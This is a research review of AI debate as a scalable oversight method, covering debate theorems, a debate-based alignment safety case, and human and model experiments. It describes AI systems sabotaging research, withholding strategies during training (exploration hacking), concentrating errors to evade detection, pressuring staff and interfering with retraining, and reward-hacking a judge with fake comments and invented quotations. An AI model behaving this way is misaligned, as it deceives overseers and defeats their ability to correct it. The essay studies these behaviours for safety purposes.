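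Both kinds of protocol still need experiments. Chen and colleagues leave open which real oversight tasks are robust and whether their protocols can run efficiently. They assume that the judge has a description of the computation and lacks only the time to run it, and they leave open what a single prover can do when people don't know how to perform the task at all. In prover-estimator debate, the judge doesn't need that description because Alice chooses how to break the question down, but her argument must be stable.

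## What must be true of judges and training for the theorems to apply?

A debate theorem describes how the best players fare in a game. To conclude that a trained system answers honestly, someone has to add at least four premises:

1. People judge the last disputed point correctly, or make only random mistakes.
2. The question has a definite answer, and people could reach it through steps they can check.
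3. Training brings the debaters to the equilibrium that the theorem describes.
4. A correct answer is also a safe one.

No debate theorem proves any of these.

### A safety case built on debate

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving, outlines one for a company that uses an AI system somewhat more capable than people to do AI research. The system works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours, on a question that would take a person one or two weeks. It sends back something like a research paper, and the company resets the datacentre. The main danger is that the system sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results. The company trains it with prover-estimator debate and keeps training it while it is in use.

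The argument rests on four claims.

| Claim | What a debate theorem could supply | What else the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium of the game | proof that debaters with realistic computing power can play it | evidence that training finds such debaters and that they don't hold back |
| In such an equilibrium, the system is rarely wrong | proof that debate gives nearly the same answers as examining every argument | evidence that examining every argument leads to the truth, and trial debates to measure human error |
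| The error rate stays low while the system is in use | nothing | evidence that continued training keeps up with new kinds of question |
| The system can't cause unacceptable harm at that error rate | nothing | an analysis of how many bad actions sabotage would take |

Theorems address only parts of two of the four claims. Even this coverage is incomplete, because the known bound on the estimator's size can exceed the size of the full argument. Buhl and colleagues call their own argument "not strong with current techniques".

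### Judges who share a mistake

Random mistakes by judges tend to cancel out over many debates, but shared mistakes don't. In 2018 Irving and colleagues worried about *belief bias*, people's tendency to judge an argument by what they already believe instead of by its logic. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob's refutation may rely on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. Irving and colleagues suggested giving more weight to better judges, asking people what they know instead of what they believe, and training people to judge. They also suggested a majority vote, which helps only if most people are right. If 60 per cent of people judge wrongly because of a shared false belief, a randomly chosen judge is wrong 60 per cent of the time, and the majority of 101 such judges is wrong about 98 per cent.

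Training can make this worse, because it rewards a debater for finding the points on which people go wrong. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that when AI systems do safety research, optimisation concentrates their mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), a post from the UK AI Security Institute, starts from a weaker assumption. People may be wrong on up to a share ε of questions, and nobody knows which ones. The post gives Bob a new power:

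1. Bob marks the questions on which he thinks people can't be trusted.
2. He may mark at most a share ε of all questions.
3. If the debate reaches a marked question, Bob decides what the answer is.

If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that still holds with a share ε of errors, wherever they fall. In the earlier example, where 75 of 100 studies favour a drug, Bob would have to mark at least 25 of the favourable ones to defeat her.

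The guarantee depends on what "all questions" means. If it means the questions people normally meet, people could get 99 per cent of them right and trained debaters could still steer every debate into the other 1 per cent. It could instead mean the questions that trained debaters put to judges. Researchers can find out what those are by running debates, but they have little reason to assume in advance that people get nearly all of them right.

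A commenter pointed out that the rule could also make Bob too strong. Suppose the debate is about whether one computer program ever stops, and the judge can consult an infallible authority on such questions. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of the questions about all programs, so Bob can mark them all. Alice then loses even if she is right, unless she can prove her answer without the authority.

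Bob can't list the marked questions because there would be far too many, so the post borrows cross-examination. The judge saves a copy of Bob early on and asks it whether to reject each question, resetting it every time. The judge also tests the copy on random questions to check that it doesn't reject too many. But the copy would have to work out a good policy for the whole debate in advance, which could be very hard.

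The same commenter asked how anyone could measure ε, since the questions that matter often have no known answers. The reply suggested that researchers could have larger teams of experts spend much more effort on some questions and see how often ordinary judges disagree with them. Or they could raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it a little. The second method finds the most protection possible without stopping useful progress, but it doesn't measure how often people are wrong.

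In practice, a model that predicts people's verdicts would judge most debates, and it could be biased or collude with the debaters. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing whether the judge model is capable of such deception, and they expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case. Most debate experiments compare judges' verdicts with known answers, so they test this premise only for the kinds of question that have known answers.

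### Questions that resist being broken down

Buhl and colleagues use *M* for a procedure that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and asks a judge about the end of every branch. Running *M* would take far too much computation. Debate is supposed to give nearly the same answers with much less work, and a theorem can show that it does. That *M*'s answers are true is a separate hypothesis. One critic of the sketch thought it very unclear that they would be true in the cases that matter, even with reasonable judges.

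People can sometimes check a step without understanding its subject. Irving and colleagues give an example from category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. Suppose both debaters agree that the free functor is the left adjoint of the forgetful functor, that there is only one forgetful functor, and that left adjoints are unique. If Alice then denies that there is only one free functor, a judge who has never heard of functors can see that she is wrong.

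Some knowledge can't be broken into steps. A physicist, for example, may sense that a conclusion is wrong without being able to say where the argument fails. Buhl and colleagues, whose own example comes from AI research, think such knowledge may be especially common there. They worry more about false claims that have convincing arguments. A debater can build such an argument by changing what a word means from one subclaim to the next, and prover-estimator debate, unlike cross-examination, doesn't guard against this.

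One reader of the sketch argued that the most important questions are forecasts, such as what will happen if a government adopts a certain policy or a company releases the next version of its system, and whether the effects will be good or bad. The answers depend on a world that includes the AI system itself and is too complex to predict by any shortcut. The reader couldn't see how a debate could come close to proving such an answer.

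The 2023 protocol for random judgements partly answers this objection, because it can handle uncertain outcomes if there is a written procedure to follow. For example, the procedure might estimate the effect of a policy from the records of 20 similar policies. A debate could then establish what the procedure would conclude without people having to carry out every step, but it couldn't establish that the procedure predicts well. Researchers would have to test that on past policies whose effects are known. The objection is therefore weak for routine forecasts but strong for decisions about a system more capable than any before it, which has no close precedents.

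Deciding whether something is "good or bad" also requires a value judgement, which Buhl and colleagues exclude from their example. One commenter on the forum version of the sketch worried about philosophical questions more generally, because people reason about them slowly and are hard to talk out of bad arguments. A reply distinguished questions whose answers take a lot of work to find from questions, such as ethical ones, that may have no true answer and that people can only settle by deliberation. On this view, the first kind is a problem for debate in technical subjects too, while the second is a separate problem that better debate protocols wouldn't solve.

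Another reply compared philosophy with physics. Suppose the debaters know relativity but can only get judges to understand Newton's laws. They could still show that a question involves speeds far beyond those at which anyone has tested Newton's laws, and the judge could decline to answer it. People would miss out on some of what the systems know, but they would get fewer wrong answers. This plan is reasonable for physics, where the limits of the tests are easy to state, but it is harder to apply to philosophy because, as the first commenter had objected, nobody can formally say where the current theories hold.

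### Whether training finds the equilibrium

Self-play has produced very strong players of Go and chess, but in 2018 Irving and colleagues knew of no theory explaining why it should settle at the best strategies. They described how training could go round in circles. Both debaters learn to be honest, and then forget how to expose lies because neither lies any more. One of them starts lying again and wins for a while. Training against a pool of older opponents sometimes prevents this. The first version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, used such a pool, but later versions did well without one.

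*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies how the number of possible moves affects learning. It treats debate as a game that the same players repeat many times. A player's *regret* is the extra reward it would have earned by playing the best single move every time. In a zero-sum game, if both players' average regret shrinks towards zero, their average play approaches an equilibrium. Standard learning methods take time that grows with the number of moves, *N*. In a debate, a move is a piece of text, and there are more than 10<sup>357</sup> ways to fill 250 characters with letters and spaces.

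An earlier theorem shows that it isn't enough for training to always find the best reply to everything the opponent has said so far. In the worst case, any efficient method that uses only such replies has regret on the order of √*N*, which here is more than 10<sup>178</sup>. But if the method adds random noise to the rewards before it picks the best reply, its regret after *T* rounds is at most on the order of √(*T* ln *N*). For 250 characters, ln *N* is about 824, so if the hidden constant is one, the average regret falls to 1 per cent of the maximum reward after about eight million rounds.

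This shows that the size of the game need not prevent learning. But it assumes an exact best reply in every round, which means finding the best argument against everything an opponent has said, and training is supposed to produce that skill.

Chen, Chen and their co-authors also tried adding noise to debates between two copies of OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 about passages that the judge couldn't see. On 100 questions, a third copy acting as judge was right more often when there was noise both in the scores shown to the debaters and in their choice of words (*p* = 0.045). This is weak evidence because they compared three kinds of noise with the same control, and three independent tests would give at least one result this strong by chance about one time in eight. The models also didn't learn from one debate to the next, so the experiment didn't test whether noise helps training converge.

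A capable debater might also withhold arguments during training. Training can only reinforce behaviour that the model tries, so if a debater never uses a counterargument it wants to hide, training can't reward it for that counterargument. This is called *exploration hacking*. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, showed that it is possible by building models that deliberately resisted reinforcement learning, although monitoring could detect them.

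Buhl and colleagues require an *exploration guarantee*, evidence that the debaters aren't passing up much reward by leaving strategies untried. Nobody yet knows how to get one. One of their ideas is to freeze Alice and train Bob further. If her reward hardly falls, they count this as evidence that she wasn't holding back. But Alice and Bob come from the same model, and if Bob is holding back too, her reward wouldn't fall either.

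Their critic thought this requirement contains most of the difficulty of making AI systems safe. Suppose a system knows a password that people can check but would never guess. If the system withholds the password, ordinary exploration won't find it. A method that always worked would have to get a system to reveal anything it knows that people can verify, which doesn't seem much easier than the original problem. The critic also expected debaters to keep improving with more training, so researchers wouldn't know when they had come close enough to equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues reply that unearned reward is at least well defined, whereas "scheming" is hard to define, let alone rule out. This is an advantage, but it doesn't make a withheld password easier to find.

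### Harmful choices among correct answers

Many tasks have more than one good answer. A research adviser, for example, can recommend any of several sensible experiments. Pfau and Irving (2025) point out in *Unexploitable search* that an AI system could use this freedom for a purpose of its own. It might always give sound advice but never mention a problem that the researchers have overlooked. A debate about whether each piece of advice is correct would not detect this.

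Suppose that ten program designs are equally good by every available test, but one contains a weakness that nobody would recognise. A system that chose at random would pick it 10 per cent of the time, and a system that wanted the weakness would pick it every time. Pfau and Irving want to force the choice to be random, using another zero-sum game:

1. Bob secretly picks a rule that labels some answers evil.
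2. Alice gives an answer.
3. If the rule doesn't label her answer evil, she wins.
4. If it does, Bob wins only if he can produce a similarly good answer that the rule doesn't label evil.

Alice doesn't know the rule, so with unlimited computing power her best strategy is to spread her answers evenly over all the good ones. If every harmful answer has a harmless one close to it that is about as good, at least half of her answers will be harmless.

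A commenter objected that Bob could just as easily pick a rule that labels the harmless answers evil. An otherwise harmless system would then have a reason to give harmful answers about half the time. The reply was that harmful answers that also score well should be rare, so an even spread would almost always be harmless, though preventing every harmful choice would take a very strong assumption that probably doesn't hold for something like hidden weaknesses in code. The game is more plausible as a way to stop a system from pursuing the same hidden aim across many tasks. The commenter preferred to penalise answers that a person would be unlikely to give, but this would tend to limit the system to human ability and would require human examples throughout training.

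### Errors that are tolerable one at a time

All the guarantees concern averages, so Buhl and colleagues limit their argument to *low-stakes* settings, where a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. Suppose one decision can do at most damage *D*, and the company retrains the system after every *k* decisions. After *T* decisions, the total shortfall compared with a perfectly aligned system is on the order of

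*D* · *k* · √*T* + *D* · ε · *T*

The first term is the loss incurred while retraining corrects mistakes. The second comes from the share ε of mistakes that debate never catches. With *k* = 10 and ε at 1 per cent, the terms are equal after a million decisions, ignoring constants. After that, the uncaught mistakes matter more, and further training with the same flawed signal doesn't reduce them.

A small error rate is acceptable only if sabotage requires many bad actions. Suppose it takes 20 in a run of 500 actions, and the error rate is 1 per cent. If errors were independent, fewer than one run in a million would contain 20 or more. But the safety case has to allow for a system that deliberately concentrates its errors in some runs. Over 100 runs, an error rate of 1 per cent permits 500 errors, enough to sabotage 25 runs.

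Buhl and colleagues add several safeguards. The company resets the datacentre between runs to make coordination harder, and a second copy of the system debates whether the finished paper is sound. The company holds several of these debates and uses the paper only if it passes all of them. Repeating the debate catches mistakes that judges notice only some of the time, but not mistakes they never notice.

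In the comments, one of the sketch's authors agreed that the low-stakes claim was its weakest part. The system might persuade staff to relax the rules, or interfere with its own retraining. In a high-stakes setting, the last two claims in the table fail, because retraining after a catastrophe comes too late. Buhl and colleagues suggest debating many candidate actions before the system takes one, but don't think this would fully solve the problem. They expect that the most dangerous superhuman systems won't be in low-stakes settings, and hope that earlier systems, used under careful conditions, could do the research needed to make later ones safe.

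### How much a theorem contributes

Buhl and colleagues defend the sketch as a way to find out which evidence is missing, and it became the basis of the alignment section of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda. A theorem has to state its conditions, and researchers can then test each one. Some conditions would have been hard to spot without a proof. For example, nobody had asked whether arguments were stable in the precise sense that prover-estimator debate requires until that proof was written. But Irving and colleagues had already listed belief bias, informal reasoning and cycles in training as worries in 2018, without the later theorems.

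*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) more broadly criticises research on alignment safety cases for tending to use them to justify a system after its developers have built it. Engineers in established safety-critical industries use safety cases throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The sketch is partly open to this criticism because it works backwards from one deployment, although it does include training and continued monitoring.

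A rough calculation supports the critics who think the argument depends mostly on its unproved premises. Suppose each of the four claims in the table has an 80 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others. The whole argument then has about a 41 per cent chance of holding. No theorem could make the second claim certain, but even if one did, that chance would rise only to 51 per cent. Most of the remaining doubt is about how people judge and how models learn, and only experiments can reduce it.

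## What have experiments with human and AI debaters found?

Most researchers testing debate have asked whether judges pick the right answer more often after a debate than with some other help or none. A few, nearly all in 2026, have trained models to win debates and checked whether the models' own answers improved. Debate has helped fairly reliably when the debaters could see a text or an image that the judge couldn't, but much less reliably when the judge could see everything and was worse at the task than the debaters.

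### Debating a handwritten digit

Irving and colleagues ran the first experiment for their 2018 paper, using MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. They trained the judge, a small neural network, to name a digit from a few randomly chosen bright pixels. Two players who could see the whole image then took turns showing the judge one bright pixel. One player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. Neither player was trained, and each chose its moves by searching through 10,000 continuations of the game and using the judge to score them.

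| Judge's accuracy | 4 pixels | 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixels, no debate | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| Debate, liar doesn't name a digit | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| Debate, liar names a digit at the start | 85.2% | 88.9% |

When the liar didn't have to name a digit, the judge could choose any of the ten, and every wrong choice counted as a win for the liar. When the liar did have to name one, the players played nine games on each image, one for each false digit, and the honest player had to win all nine. It still did much better under this rule. Without the rule, the liar could wait to see which pixels the honest player revealed and steer the judge towards whatever digit still fitted. Moving last also helped. With four pixels and no named digit, the honest player won 68.4 per cent of games when it moved second and 51.0 per cent when it moved first.

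The liar's task was unusually hard because it could choose misleading pixels but couldn't lie about what they showed. Most of the lies that still worked claimed that another digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that players could reveal only bright pixels, which prevented an honest player from disproving an 8 by showing a dark pixel where an 8 has ink.

Irving and colleagues also played a version in which people argued in ordinary language over whether a photograph showed a cat or a dog. Each debater could reveal one pixel to the judge in the whole debate. They found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, but played it only informally and reported no figures.

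### Readers in a hurry

The next experiments used people and longer texts. QuALITY is a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, most of them science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues paid 14 writers to read the stories and argue for an assigned answer, right or wrong, with up to three supporting quotations. Writers earned a bonus each time a judge chose their answer. The judges were 194 workers on Mechanical Turk, who had 90 seconds to choose between two answers. There were three conditions: the story alone, the story with the quotations, and the story with both the quotations and the arguments.

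Judges were most accurate when given the quotations without the arguments, and least accurate when given only the story. In a survey afterwards, a quarter of the judges said they mistrusted the arguments. The two writers on each question worked independently, so nobody pointed out the flaws in misleading arguments.

In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added that step by having new writers rebut the earlier arguments. The judges were the better-performing half of the 32 people who had taken part in a trial. They had up to five minutes for each judgment and could decline to answer.

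| After the rebuttals | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story and quotations | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Story, quotations and arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Story and quotations, wrong answers cost more | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Story, quotations and arguments, wrong answers cost more | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

The arguments made no significant difference in either case. Bad writing doesn't explain this, since two raters gave the sampled arguments and rebuttals an average score above 7 out of 10. But the writers never debated each other directly, and the judges could look things up in the story themselves. The results are good evidence against a quick exchange of arguments as a reading aid, but weaker evidence against longer debates on questions whose answers the judge can't look up.

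### Hiding the text

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues from the same research group no longer let the judge read the story. The judge saw only the debaters' arguments and the short quotations they chose to reveal. One human debater defended the right answer and another defended a wrong one. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent in consultancies, where a single expert argued for an answer that was wrong half the time.

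Michael and colleagues attributed 46 per cent of judges' errors in debates to mistakes by the honest debater, which a better debater would make less often. They attributed 52 per cent of the errors in consultancies to consultants obscuring the relevant evidence, which a better consultant would do more often. This suggests that debate's advantage over consultancy should grow as the experts improve, but it's an extrapolation from how people made mistakes. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate no longer had an advantage.

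Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, published in 2024. Again the judge had to choose between two answers to a question about a story it could not read. Language models acting as judges were right 76 per cent of the time after a debate and 48 per cent without one. For human judges, the figures were 88 and 60 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so a judge with neither the story nor a debate is an easy baseline to beat.

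Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive, for example by having a model write several arguments and keeping the one that a GPT-4 judge rated highest. Judges became more accurate when both debaters were more persuasive. The extra skill helped debaters argue for right answers more than for wrong ones. This is some of the clearest evidence that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, but the task favours the honest debater, who can often quote a passage that settles the question.

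In *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025), the information withheld from the judge was an image rather than a text. Two models that could see the image answered questions about it and debated only those on which they disagreed, so neither had to defend an answer other than its own. Judges were consistently more accurate after debates than after consultancies, and after debates they were also more accurate than the models' own answers in most cases. But when one model was much better than the other, as when Molmo-O debated Qwen2.5-VL on one set of questions, debate and consultancy both made the answers worse, apparently because the judge couldn't tell which model to trust.

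### Consultancy as a comparison

Consultancy can be an even easier baseline to beat. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael mentioned that the AI judge in one set of consultancies believed the consultant about 90 per cent of the time. Suppose a judge believes the consultant that often whether or not the consultant is right. If the rules make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time, the judge will be right half the time, however much the consultant knows. If the consultant can choose its own answer and chooses correctly 70 per cent of the time, the judge will be right 66 per cent of the time.

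A debate protocol that produced 60 per cent accuracy would therefore compare well with the first consultant and badly with the second. The second version, called *open consultancy*, is closer to how people use AI systems, since the system normally picks the answer it defends. The first version, in which the consultant is assigned an answer, is a better test of what happens when a system tries to mislead its supervisor. Experiments with assigned consultants can show that an opponent protects a judge from a liar, but they don't show that the judge needs a debate.

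### When the judge can see the whole problem

Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind separated these comparisons in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, published in 2024. They used weaker language models to judge stronger ones on reading comprehension, mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant had to defend an assigned answer. Debate also beat the judge working alone on reading comprehension, where the judge couldn't see the passage. On the other tasks, where the judge could see the full question, debate only sometimes helped.

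Stronger debaters made the judges more accurate, but by less than Khan and colleagues had found. A smaller replication with seven models gave similar results. Debate was only slightly better than consultancy and not consistently better than the judge working alone. More persuasive debaters no longer led to more accurate verdicts when the judge lacked skill rather than information.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps a judge of this kind. They used 976 programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring a rule from coloured grids. One copy of the stronger model proposed a solution, and another copy, the critic, chose whether to agree with it. The weaker judge saw the problem and the solution and decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the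 proposer argued for its solution without a critic.

They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge recognises correct solutions and how well it recognises incorrect ones. If 70 per cent of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts them all has an accuracy of 70 per cent but a macro-F1 of 41 per cent.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change with debate, in points |
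|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

The two small changes are not statistically significant. The gap between debater and judge in solving problems doesn't explain the pattern, because the first two rows have almost the same gap but very different results. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. In the two pairs where debate didn't help, the critic was no better at this than the judge. The judges also did much less checking themselves once there was a critic, and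 merely summarised its objections.

This explanation is plausible, but Elasky and colleagues drew it from five pairs and call it a hypothesis. Where debate did help, the judges accepted fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before. That is useful for training, since accepting a wrong solution teaches the model to repeat it. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference.

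A commenter on the forum version of *When does debate help a weak judge* objected that the protocol is closer to a grader with extra steps than to a debate. The critic has no reason to mislead the judge, because it can agree with the proposer and both can win. The researchers agreed that their protocol wasn't adversarial. So the study provides evidence about the value of an independent second opinion, but it doesn't test whether that opinion still helps when the critic is trying to beat the proposer.

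In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues studied how the success of oversight depends on the gap in skill between the overseer and the system being overseen. They measured the gap in Elo points, the chess rating scale on which a 400-point lead means about ten wins for every loss. At that gap, the weaker overseer succeeded about 52 per cent of the time in debate, and between 9 and 14 per cent of the time in three other games, which involved hidden roles, backdoors in code and simulated attacks. Even the success rate in debate gives little protection, and the rates in all four games fell as the overseen system became stronger.

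### Judges who start out wrong

Human judges often have opinions before a debate starts, and belief bias was one of the worries in the 2018 paper. Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested people and language models as judges of factual claims on contested subjects such as COVID-19. They chose some judges with mainstream views and some with sceptical ones. Human judges were about ten percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. The researchers also gave language models profiles of real judges to imitate. These model judges were right 78.5 per cent of the time when the debaters knew the profile and 77.3 per cent when they didn't. The largest gap between debate and consultancy for any type of judge was 19 points.

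Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few participants would know well, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated in three turns of up to 100 words each. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read one debate, and chose again.

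| Human judges | Before | After | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| One judge, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| One judge, debate, then a question on a related claim | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Several judges, weighted vote after debate | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

The first row shows that people changed their minds in the right direction more often than in the wrong one, but not that they ended up knowing the answer. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. If all 92 had guessed, at least 53 would have been right about one time in eleven. The debate group ended nine points above the consultancy group, but with groups this small a gap of that size could easily be chance. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related claims, but their test in the third row doesn't support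 this.

Debate didn't reliably help the language models that served as judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Both models already knew most of the answers, so debate had less room to improve their accuracy than it had with people.

Larger panels of models didn't help either. When several copies of the same model discussed a debate, correct minorities gave in more often than incorrect ones, even when the correct judges had been more confident. The effect reversed when the panel combined different models. This is a reason to be careful about replacing a single judge with a jury, since copies of one model are the easiest jury to assemble.

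### Training models to debate

In all the experiments so far, the debaters either had no training in debate or only picked the best of several attempts. Debate is meant to be a training method, and training puts much more pressure on the judge. Anthropic (2023) described an early design in which two debaters and a judge shared a single transcript. The judge learned from questions with known answers, and the debaters improved by self-play. The judge assessed the entire argument instead of following one disputed point, which makes the process less brittle but means some questions take a great deal of work to settle.

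In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a Llama model on debates about stories hidden from the judge. They first trained the judge to be calibrated, so that it wouldn't just believe whoever was speaking. As the debaters got better at beating other versions of themselves, the judge became more accurate. Training consultants to be more persuasive did not improve the judge's accuracy, even in versions of consultancy designed to make the comparison fairer. The study was the first to show that training debaters to win could lead to better verdicts, though it used the kind of task on which debate had already done well.

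In 2025, Hao Lang and colleagues used debates to train the supervisor, whereas the 2018 proposal uses them to train the debaters. They studied *weak-to-strong generalisation*, in which a strong model learns from labels given by a weak model, its supervisor. They had strong models debate and used the results to train the weak model before it did the labelling, and reported that the strong model learned more as a result.

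In 2026, two groups trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker model as the judge. In both experiments, a solver proposed a solution and a critic tried to convince the judge that the solution was wrong. The researchers knew the right answers but didn't use them in the debate training, so they could check whether the solver was learning mathematics or learning to fool the judge. They compared debate with training a solver on the judge's verdicts alone, and with training it directly on the right answers, which should give close to the best possible result.

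In *Research update*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The solver's accuracy rose in every run, and with the weak judge, debate's result fell between those of the two baselines. But the judge got worse. In the longer version of the debate, it increasingly rejected correct solutions after about 50 training steps. The critic had learned to denounce every solution in strong language. Sometimes it agreed with the solver at first, then attacked the solution in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

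The solver kept improving anyway, probably because a correct solution was still its best chance of winning. Wells and colleagues present this as an illustration. They used one random seed and put more work into the debate prompts than into the comparison prompts. When they used Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge as well, debate did no better than consultancy, because that judge could tell right from wrong solutions almost perfectly from the start.

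In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) report the strongest result so far. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdict is the reward.) They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on harder problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge.

Without a critic, the solver soon learned to exploit the judge. By the time training was 30 per cent complete, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained fake comments from the judge or the critic. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and the solver's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. With a critic, the reliability of the judge's verdicts held roughly steady for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak.

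| Training signal | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge's verdict on the solution | 72.6% |
| The judge's verdict after a debate | 74.7% |
| The right answers | 77.3% |

The gain at the peak is only about two points. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate is better than the first method at 99.9 per cent, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because their calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They consider it more important that accuracy didn't collapse. On a task with no known answers, nobody could tell when to stop training, so a method that gets worse after its peak is risky even if the peak is high.

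In early trials with no limit on length, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by penalising critiques above a limit of 50 to 150 words. They think debate training will by default produce a critic that fools the judge, unless the rules restrict the players. They also told the critic in its prompt to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, but by the end of training it rarely did, because it was rewarded for making the solver lose.

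They then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. The critic began to invent quotations and claim that the solver had misread the question, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply restored most of the lost accuracy. Elasky and colleagues had found that replies added nothing, but their critics were under no pressure to win.

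In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for getting the judge to reach the true verdict, whether that meant attacking the solution or defending it. The critic improved only slowly, even though another version of it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones quite well. So its main difficulty was getting the judge to accept the truth, not recognizing it, possibly because the judge was stubborn or its verdicts were too noisy to learn from. The rules may have made this harder. The judge decided whether the final answer was correct, so finding a mistake in one step didn't settle the debate, and the judge might still have had to solve the problem itself.

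#### Whether the critic needs training

Adversarial training is expensive and can be unstable, so it matters whether the critic needs training at all. Arcadia Alignment's 2026 report *Debate with self play best of N optimization* tested this without training any model. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, at a cost of about $500. A weaker model judged the results. The researchers could then simulate a better-trained solver or critic by favouring the texts that the judge scored highest for that player.

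On programming problems and Lean proofs, choosing the solutions the judge liked best raised the solver's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic largely corrected this, though a critic that picked its most effective critiques did not do measurably better than one that picked at random. Letting the solver reply helped on programming and ARC puzzles but hurt on Lean proofs, where giving the solver more room to think worked better.

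Kenton and colleagues found the opposite in preliminary experiments. Debate with an untrained critic did no better than the judge alone, so they concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the solver. They used reinforcement learning, which can discover new tricks that a fixed critic can't adapt to. Arcadia Alignment instead chose among 50 texts, which can only find tricks that the model already uses now and then. Its main experiment also used only 28 questions, chosen because the solver often got them wrong, and it says that its method couldn't detect small benefits from a better critic. The evidence from Kenton and colleagues is more relevant to long training runs, but neither group has published a full comparison.

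### The experiments side by side

Nearly all of these debates were free-form, meaning that the debaters argued about the whole answer. The exception is Guan and Hou's attempt to train models with the prover-estimator game. In the table, "skill" means that the judge could see the question and all the material but was worse at the task than the debaters.

| Study | Task | Judge's disadvantage | Format | Trained debaters? | Result |
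|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues, 2018 | handwritten digits | sees 4 or 6 pixels | one pixel per turn | no, search only | accuracy up from 48.2% to 85.2% and from 59.4% to 88.9% |
| Parrish and colleagues, 2022, one turn | reading | 90 seconds with the text | free-form | no, people | no gain |
| Parrish and colleagues, 2022, two turns | reading | 5 minutes with the text | free-form | no, people | no gain |
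| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | reading | no text | free-form | no, people | 84%, against 74% with consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | reading | no text | free-form | no, best of several attempts | models 76%, against 48% alone; people 88%, against 60% alone |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | reading, maths, code, logic, images | no text, or skill | free-form | no | beats assigned consultancy; beats the judge alone reliably only when the text is hidden |
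| Arnesen and colleagues, 2024 | reading | no text | free-form | yes | judge more accurate as debaters improve |
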